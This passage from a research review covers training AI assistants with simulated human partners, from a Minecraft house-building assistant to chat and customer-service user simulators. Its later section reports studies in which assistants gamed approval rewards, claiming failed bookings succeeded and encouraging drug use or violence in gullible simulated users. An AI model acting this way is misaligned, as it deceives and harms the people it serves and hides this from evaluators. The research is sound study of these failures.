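3. It works out the resulting state from the game's rules and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted block types. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't visited before.
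4. The network estimates the value of that situation, and the search uses this to update the values of the actions that led there.

The simulated human action is evidence about the goal, because people tend to place blocks that belong in the house. The search therefore scores the human's block with the goal prediction made after that action, and the assistant's block with the prediction made before it. The assistant has no access to the blueprint, so its choice isn't evidence about the goal, and the earlier prediction gives the same average with less noise.

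An example with invented numbers shows how this works. The walls of a house are three rows high. The goal prediction gives a 60% chance that there should be a fourth row, which the person hasn't started. If the house has a fourth row, the human model would start it on the next step half the time, so the network predicts a 30% chance of seeing this. There is also one foundation block left that certainly has to go. The assistant can dig out that block, place a block in the fourth row or wait. Looking two steps ahead with γ = 0.95 gives these values:

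- **Dig:** This earns 1 point now. If the person then starts the fourth row, the assistant can add to it for another certain point. If they don't, the chance of a fourth row falls to 0.3/0.7, or 43%, and the assistant waits. The value is 1 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 1.285.
- **Place:** This earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average now and a certain point on the next step, so the value is 0.2 + 0.95 = 1.15.
- **Wait:** This earns nothing now and a certain point on the next step, so the value is 0.95.

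The search rescales the values so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. To keep the arithmetic short, this example gives the search these values from the start instead of having it estimate them. With 20 simulations and a search constant of 1, the selection rule gives the following result.

| Action | Policy before the search | Rescaled value | Simulations | Probability after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
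| Dig | 30% | 1 | 16 | 89% |
| Place | 50% | 0.60 | 4 | 11% |
| Wait | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The final probabilities are proportional to each action's number of simulations raised to the power 1.5, which gives 64 for digging and 8 for placing. The assistant will most likely dig first and watch what the person does with the wall. In training, the policy would also move toward these probabilities, so it would suggest digging sooner next time.

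An error in the human model can change what the assistant does. Suppose that, in the example, real people who need a fourth row start it on the next step 90% of the time, not the 50% the human model predicts. If a person doesn't start it, the chance that they want one is then only 13%, but the assistant still estimates 43%. If the initial estimate had been 70%, the assistant's new estimate would be 54%, enough to start building the row, while the correct figure would be 19%. Plain clones build more slowly than people, so an assistant trained with one probably learns too little from what people leave undone, which is another reason to prefer piKL.

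### Results with simulated builders

With the clone as its partner, AssistanceZero reduced the clone's block actions from 200 to 158 and built 27% of the house, almost four times as much as the best PPO assistant. It did just as well when it acted directly on the network's policy, without search during the test, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation at each move. However, AssistanceZero trained for about 8.2 million steps, compared with 4.9 million for PPO.

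Without memory, AssistanceZero built nothing (−0.6%, compared with 25.2% for the full version in the same test), as one would expect if it has to collect evidence over an episode. Without the term that compares new goal predictions with old ones, it built 18.1%, though error margins of about 5 points make the size of that effect uncertain.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried adding goal prediction to PPO, but it didn't improve their best PPO assistant. Learning to predict the house is apparently not enough if the agent has no good way to use the prediction. AssistanceZero's search uses the prediction directly to estimate the reward for each block.

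They then trained an AssistanceZero assistant with piKL as the human model and compared it with two assistants trained by imitation. For the first, they had the clone build 10,000 houses and trained a network to predict the clone's actions without access to the blueprint. This assistant takes the action it predicts the human would take next, much as autocomplete does. For the second, they trained that network further on recordings of the experienced player who had helped people build. The table shows the results with the piKL model as the partner.

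| Assistant | House complete | Human model's block actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates the human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the human model 66 block actions, or 27%. Its margin of error was 11 actions, compared with 4 for the other assistants, which suggests it was tested on about a hundred episodes rather than the 1,000 the paper mentions. The difference is still much too large to be due to chance.

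The comparison favors AssistanceZero in two ways. It had trained with the same human model that it met in the test, while the other two assistants hadn't. And the assistant that imitates the helper learned from recordings of only nine episodes, all with the same player. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for it, but no choice of settings can make up for so little data. The houses in the test were new to all the assistants, so the results show that AssistanceZero can help with unfamiliar houses, but not that it can help an unfamiliar partner.

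### Eight human models tested against one another

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of eight human models: the PPO and AlphaZero builders, the three clones, and a piKL version of each clone. They then tested every assistant with all eight models, for 100 episodes per pair, to see how well it worked with partners it hadn't trained with.

In most pairs, the human model took fewer block actions with the assistant than alone, and the pair completed at least as much of the house. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall on both measures, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. Partly for this reason, the researchers used the piKL model that was based on all 18 episodes in the rest of their experiments.

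The models trained by reinforcement learning likely did poorly for two reasons. They build so fast that an assistant has little time to help, and they typically assign very low probabilities to the moves people make. Inferring a goal with Bayes' rule involves comparing these probabilities across goals, and when all of them are tiny, small errors can make one goal look thousands of times more likely than another. An assistant trained with such a model may therefore draw badly wrong conclusions about the goal from ordinary human behavior.

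Like scores with a human proxy in Overcooked, the test can't reveal errors that the models share. Six of the eight models came from the same 18 recorded episodes, so an assistant trained with any of them was tested mostly with models derived from the same data as its training partner. This should favor clones and piKL models over the two models trained only for reward. The test is fairer for comparing clones with piKL models, since each had three versions in it.

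### Sixteen people and four conditions

The human study had 16 participants, each with a different house that no assistant had seen. Each person built their house five times, first alone for practice and then under four conditions: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with the assistant that imitates the human helper, and with an experienced human player. People get faster as they repeat a house, so each condition came equally often in each position in the order. Participants weren't told which assistant they had, or whether the assistants differed.

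| Assistant | Average helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the human helper | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Experienced human player | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

With AssistanceZero, people needed significantly fewer block actions than when they built alone (p < 0.05). The test was one-sided, checking only for a reduction, and a two-sided test would double the p-value. The number of actions is a sensible measure because it includes the work of removing blocks the assistant got wrong. It doesn't measure time, though, and a person could place fewer blocks but spend longer watching the assistant.

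Laidlaw and colleagues have published videos of three kinds of help. In one, the assistant waits until the person has outlined the foundation and then digs out the blocks inside. In another, the person starts a roof and moves on to a different part of the house while the assistant continues the roof. In the third, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps remove the rest.

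The third case shows the human model's second role especially clearly. Breaking one block directly corrects only one cell, so the assistant has to infer the error in the other cells from what it has learned about houses and its simulated partners' behavior. Participants specifically praised this ability, and they described the assistant that imitates the helper as no help at all. The videos are selected examples, so they show that the assistant can do these things but not how often it does.

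The study is good evidence that an assistant can train entirely with a simulated person and still help real people when it doesn't know their goal. It doesn't show how much of this success is due to the human model, because participants never tried assistants trained with different human models. An assistant trained with the plain clone might have done just as well or much worse. The two artificial assistants that participants tried differed in their algorithm, their training data and whether they had practised with a partner, so the gap between 3.1 and 1.7 can't be attributed to piKL.

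The study also does not show how much of the assistant's behavior is fitted to piKL's mistakes. The researchers could use the study's recordings to check how well piKL predicts people who play with the finished assistant, and which of the assistant's wrong blocks result from a false prediction about the person.

To isolate the effect of the human model, researchers would need to train several AssistanceZero assistants that differ only in their human model, for example a plain clone, piKL and the AlphaZero builder, and have the same people play with all of them. If 16 people each try every assistant once, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations of the within-person differences. The gap between piKL and a plain clone may well be smaller, so the study should be larger. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*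 (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of comparison for chat assistants, with 283 participants.

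## Simulated users for training language-model assistants

Like the Minecraft assistant, a chat assistant must infer what its partner wants from what the partner does. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose training language models in an assistance game in which each message is an action and the conversation so far is the state. The hidden goal is a written description of a task. One language model plays a user who wants the task done, and the assistant sees only the messages. At the end, a second model that has the description judges whether the task is complete. For a coding assistant, the goal could instead be a set of tests that the finished program must pass, including some that the user doesn't know about.

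They compare this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate single responses and the model learns to earn high ratings. That method can reward a model for fooling the raters, and it gives the model little reason to ask a question that helps only later. In the proposed game, an assistant that convinced the user that a broken program worked would still get a low reward from the judge. An assistant would also gain from asking questions, because the reward depends on how the whole conversation turns out.

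Laidlaw and colleagues describe this as future work and did not test it. The judge would reduce the incentive to fool the user, but the assistant could still learn habits that work only with the simulated user. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. Asking first costs 0.2 of the user's time and settles the matter with probability q, and otherwise the assistant has to guess anyway. Asking is then worth

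q + 0.5(1 − q) − 0.2 = 0.3 + 0.5q,

which beats guessing if q is above 0.4. With a simulated user who always answers clearly, asking is worth 0.8, so the assistant learns to ask. If real people answer clearly only 20% of the time, asking them is worth 0.4 and guessing would be better. Even a perfect judge wouldn't correct this, because the error is in the user.

### Prompted and fitted users

The most common way to simulate a user is to instruct an assistant model to play one. A prompted user needs no new data, but it isn't a clone, because a clone in the strict sense is fitted to the messages that people write to assistants.

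In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a user model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o first summarized what each person wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM-8b then learned to predict the person's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and when the person would end the conversation. This is behavior cloning in which each action is a token (a word or part of a word).

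In conversations from people who were not in the training data, UserLM-8b typically gave the person's next token a probability of 23%, while a prompted assistant model of about the same size gave it 5%. The table compares UserLM-8b with a stronger prompted model.

| Test | Prompted GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood that its first message is human-written, according to an AI-text detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
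| Doesn't try to answer its own question when the assistant asks it to | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests something else | 71% | 95% | – |
| Ends conversations where the person did (F1 score, out of 100) | 1 | 64 | – |

Naous and colleagues then had both simulated users bring 65 mathematics and programming tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% with the prompted GPT-4o user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. They consider the lower score more realistic. But UserLM-8b also mentioned less of the necessary information (about 76%, against 85%) and often added demands of its own, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. These faults may explain part of the drop, and no people did the same tasks, so it is unclear which score is closer to what the assistant would achieve with real users.

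### Simulated customers compared with real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made that kind of comparison for customer service, using 165 airline and retail tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. In each task, a customer makes a request and an agent has to carry it out within company policy. A GPT-5.2 agent handled every task with real people (451 in total) and with 31 simulated users.

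The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most general-purpose models were easier customers than people, and the agent's success rate reached 77.8% with some of them. Models prompted to act as users tended to give all their details at once and rarely showed real frustration. When GPT-4o was prompted this way, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

UserLM-8b and three other models specialized for human-like behavior had the opposite effect, with success rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following complex instructions, and they don't see the lower rates as a sign of realism. On an overall index of similarity to people, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 and the best prompted user 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. UserLM-8b had learned from general chatbot conversations, and in this new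 setting it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Distribution shift can therefore affect a fitted user as well as an Overcooked clone.

A simulated user trained on human behavior can also do well on these tasks. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that one such simulator nearly matched real customers in how it reacted to the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which had far more training as assistants, were among the weakest at behaving like customers.

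Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to keep behavior-cloned simulated users from drifting off task or stopping early. They trained one further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for stating every part of its task, ending at the right time and writing messages that a second network classified as real. When they kept the second network fixed, the simulated user learned within 75 training steps to get this classification by writing fewer, much longer messages, so they retrained the second network every 25 steps.

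In results from October 2026, 46.2% of a new user simulator's conversations both covered the task and passed as natural, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. The standard for naturalness was lenient: a conversation had to fool at least one of three detectors. The figures describe only the simulated conversations, so they don't show how much an assistant would learn from them.

### Looking several turns ahead

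Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant with a prompted user, played by GPT-4o-mini. Their reward for a response m depends on where it leads. If h is the conversation so far and f is a simulated continuation, the reward is

E[R(h, m, f)], where R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement.

The middle term penalizes long conversations, and another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and the amount of computation required.

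In tests with simulated users, training Llama 3.1 8B with this method raised its accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 11.0% to 16.5% and its engagement score when editing documents from 46 to 92 out of 100. In a separate test, 201 people each wrote a document with one assistant. The trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model.

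Training with a prompted user can therefore help real people, but it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the simulated user, because the reward directly favors engagement and brevity. When Wu and colleagues applied the same reward without looking ahead to later turns, the assistant did worse in simulation, but they did not test that version with participants.

The assistant may also have learned to ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model. It also asked in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%. One participant complained about having to repeat information. Practice with an overly cooperative user could produce this habit, but so could the reward for engagement.

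### One assistant, different simulated users

Suh and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of the 2019 Overcooked study and present it as building on that work. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. One user was a model with CollabLLM's instructions for playing a user, and another was the same model trained on about 269,000 real conversations. Two judge models were given the user's goal, which the assistant didn't have, and scored each conversation. This setup is close to the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, although the judges rated response quality as well as task completion.

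In the test with people, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. At each turn, they saw responses from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. The table shows these results below the judges' scores (0 to 100) from simulated conversations.

| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with the prompted user | Trained with the fitted user |
|---|---|---|---|
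| The prompted user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| The fitted user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A second fitted user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People: win rate against the original | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the prompted user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points but made no detectable difference to people. The assistant trained with the fitted user beat the original, and it also beat the assistant trained with the prompted user in 57.3% of comparisons. Both differences were modest but statistically significant. Like the Overcooked studies, which used a game, these results from conversation show that training with a model of real people can improve results with people.

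In the first row, the assistant trained with the fitted user did just as well with the prompted user as the assistant that had practised with that user. The assistant trained with the prompted user therefore doesn't seem to have found a special trick for pleasing it. More likely, the prompted user was a poor partner because it was easy to please and gave the assistant too little practice with vague or difficult messages.

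Variety may explain part of the fitted user's advantage. On a benchmark made from real conversations, the assistant trained with the basic prompted user had a win rate of 55.4% against the original assistant. The rate rose to 61.3% when the prompted user started from real first messages and took on varied personalities, and to 68.4% with the fitted user. A larger fitted user raised the rate to 75.0% and also predicted real messages better. Larger prompted users brought no significant gain.

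The second fitted user serves the same purpose as the human proxy in Overcooked. Suh and colleagues fitted it to conversations from a separate dataset, mostly with newer assistants. It ranked the assistants correctly but exaggerated the benefit of training with the prompted user. The assistant trained that way gained 12 points with the second fitted user but had no measurable gain with people. The judges may explain part of this difference, because the assistant had been trained to score well with judges of the same kind.

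The lack of improvement with people seems to conflict with the results of CollabLLM, which used the same instructions for its simulated user. The two studies differ in their rewards, their assistant models and how people tested the assistants, and neither study isolates which difference explains the results. CollabLLM's participants had a whole conversation with one assistant. In Suh and colleagues' study, each conversation continued from whichever response the participant preferred, so an assistant that asked a useful question might never get to use the answer.

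Fitted users can also get stuck, much like Overcooked clones. Suh and colleagues' model sometimes repeated its previous message, so they had it try again with slightly more randomness. Carroll and colleagues had similarly made stuck clones take a random action.

### Exploiting a simulated user

The clearest examples of exploitation come from assistants whose reward is the user's approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. The assistant learned to claim that a failed flight booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted to hear that. They used GPT-4o-mini to check the responses for most of these behaviors and tracked how often the behaviors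 appeared during training.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy users were susceptible, meaning they were described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and give the others appropriate advice, even when two users' messages were almost identical except for the description of their character. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change from the original model.

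Williams and colleagues created these simulated users by prompting rather than behavior cloning, and wrote the weakness into them. The experiment shows that an assistant can learn through training to find a rare weakness in simulated users and exploit it selectively, but it doesn't show how common that weakness is among real people. The researchers did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons.

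When they used a second model to remove conversations it considered harmful from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but still steered users away from booking. A judge that checked whether the ticket existed would reward neither tactic. But even checking the outcome can be unreliable. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 71% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

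An agent can also overfit to a simulated user when its reward depends on the task. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes training customer-service agents with a language model prompted to play the user. When the user's replies were almost deterministic, the agent kept earning high rewards in training while its score on a separate benchmark fell. With a more random user, the benchmark score did not fall. This overfitting resembles that of the Overcooked planner, which depended on one deterministic clone, although the benchmark here also used simulated customers.

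In *MIMESIS* (October 2026), Phan, Huynh and colleagues followed the method used in games more closely. They fitted a user model to human conversations, trained it further to show realistic habits such as not answering questions, and then froze it. The agent they trained with this model did better with nine other simulated users than one trained with prompted GPT-5.5. This shows that the agent can cope with unfamiliar simulators, but not whether it would also do better with people.

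Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds 63.6% of the time with real customers and 82% to 84% with the strongest prompted simulators. The 63.6% is identical to the figure Zhou and colleagues measured with a GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap could come from GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

Whether assistants exploit fitted users is still debated. Suh and colleagues warn of the same risk as with Overcooked clones, but their scores show no sign of it. The assistant trained with the fitted user gained 21.6 points with that user and 21.7 with the second fitted user. But like the clone and the proxy in Overcooked, the two fitted users may share errors that this comparison can't reveal.

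Besides refitting the simulated user to conversations with the current assistant, Suh and colleagues suggest starting from a real conversation and simulating only the next turn or two, which would leave fewer turns for errors to build up. But the assistant might then never learn to ask questions whose benefit comes later.
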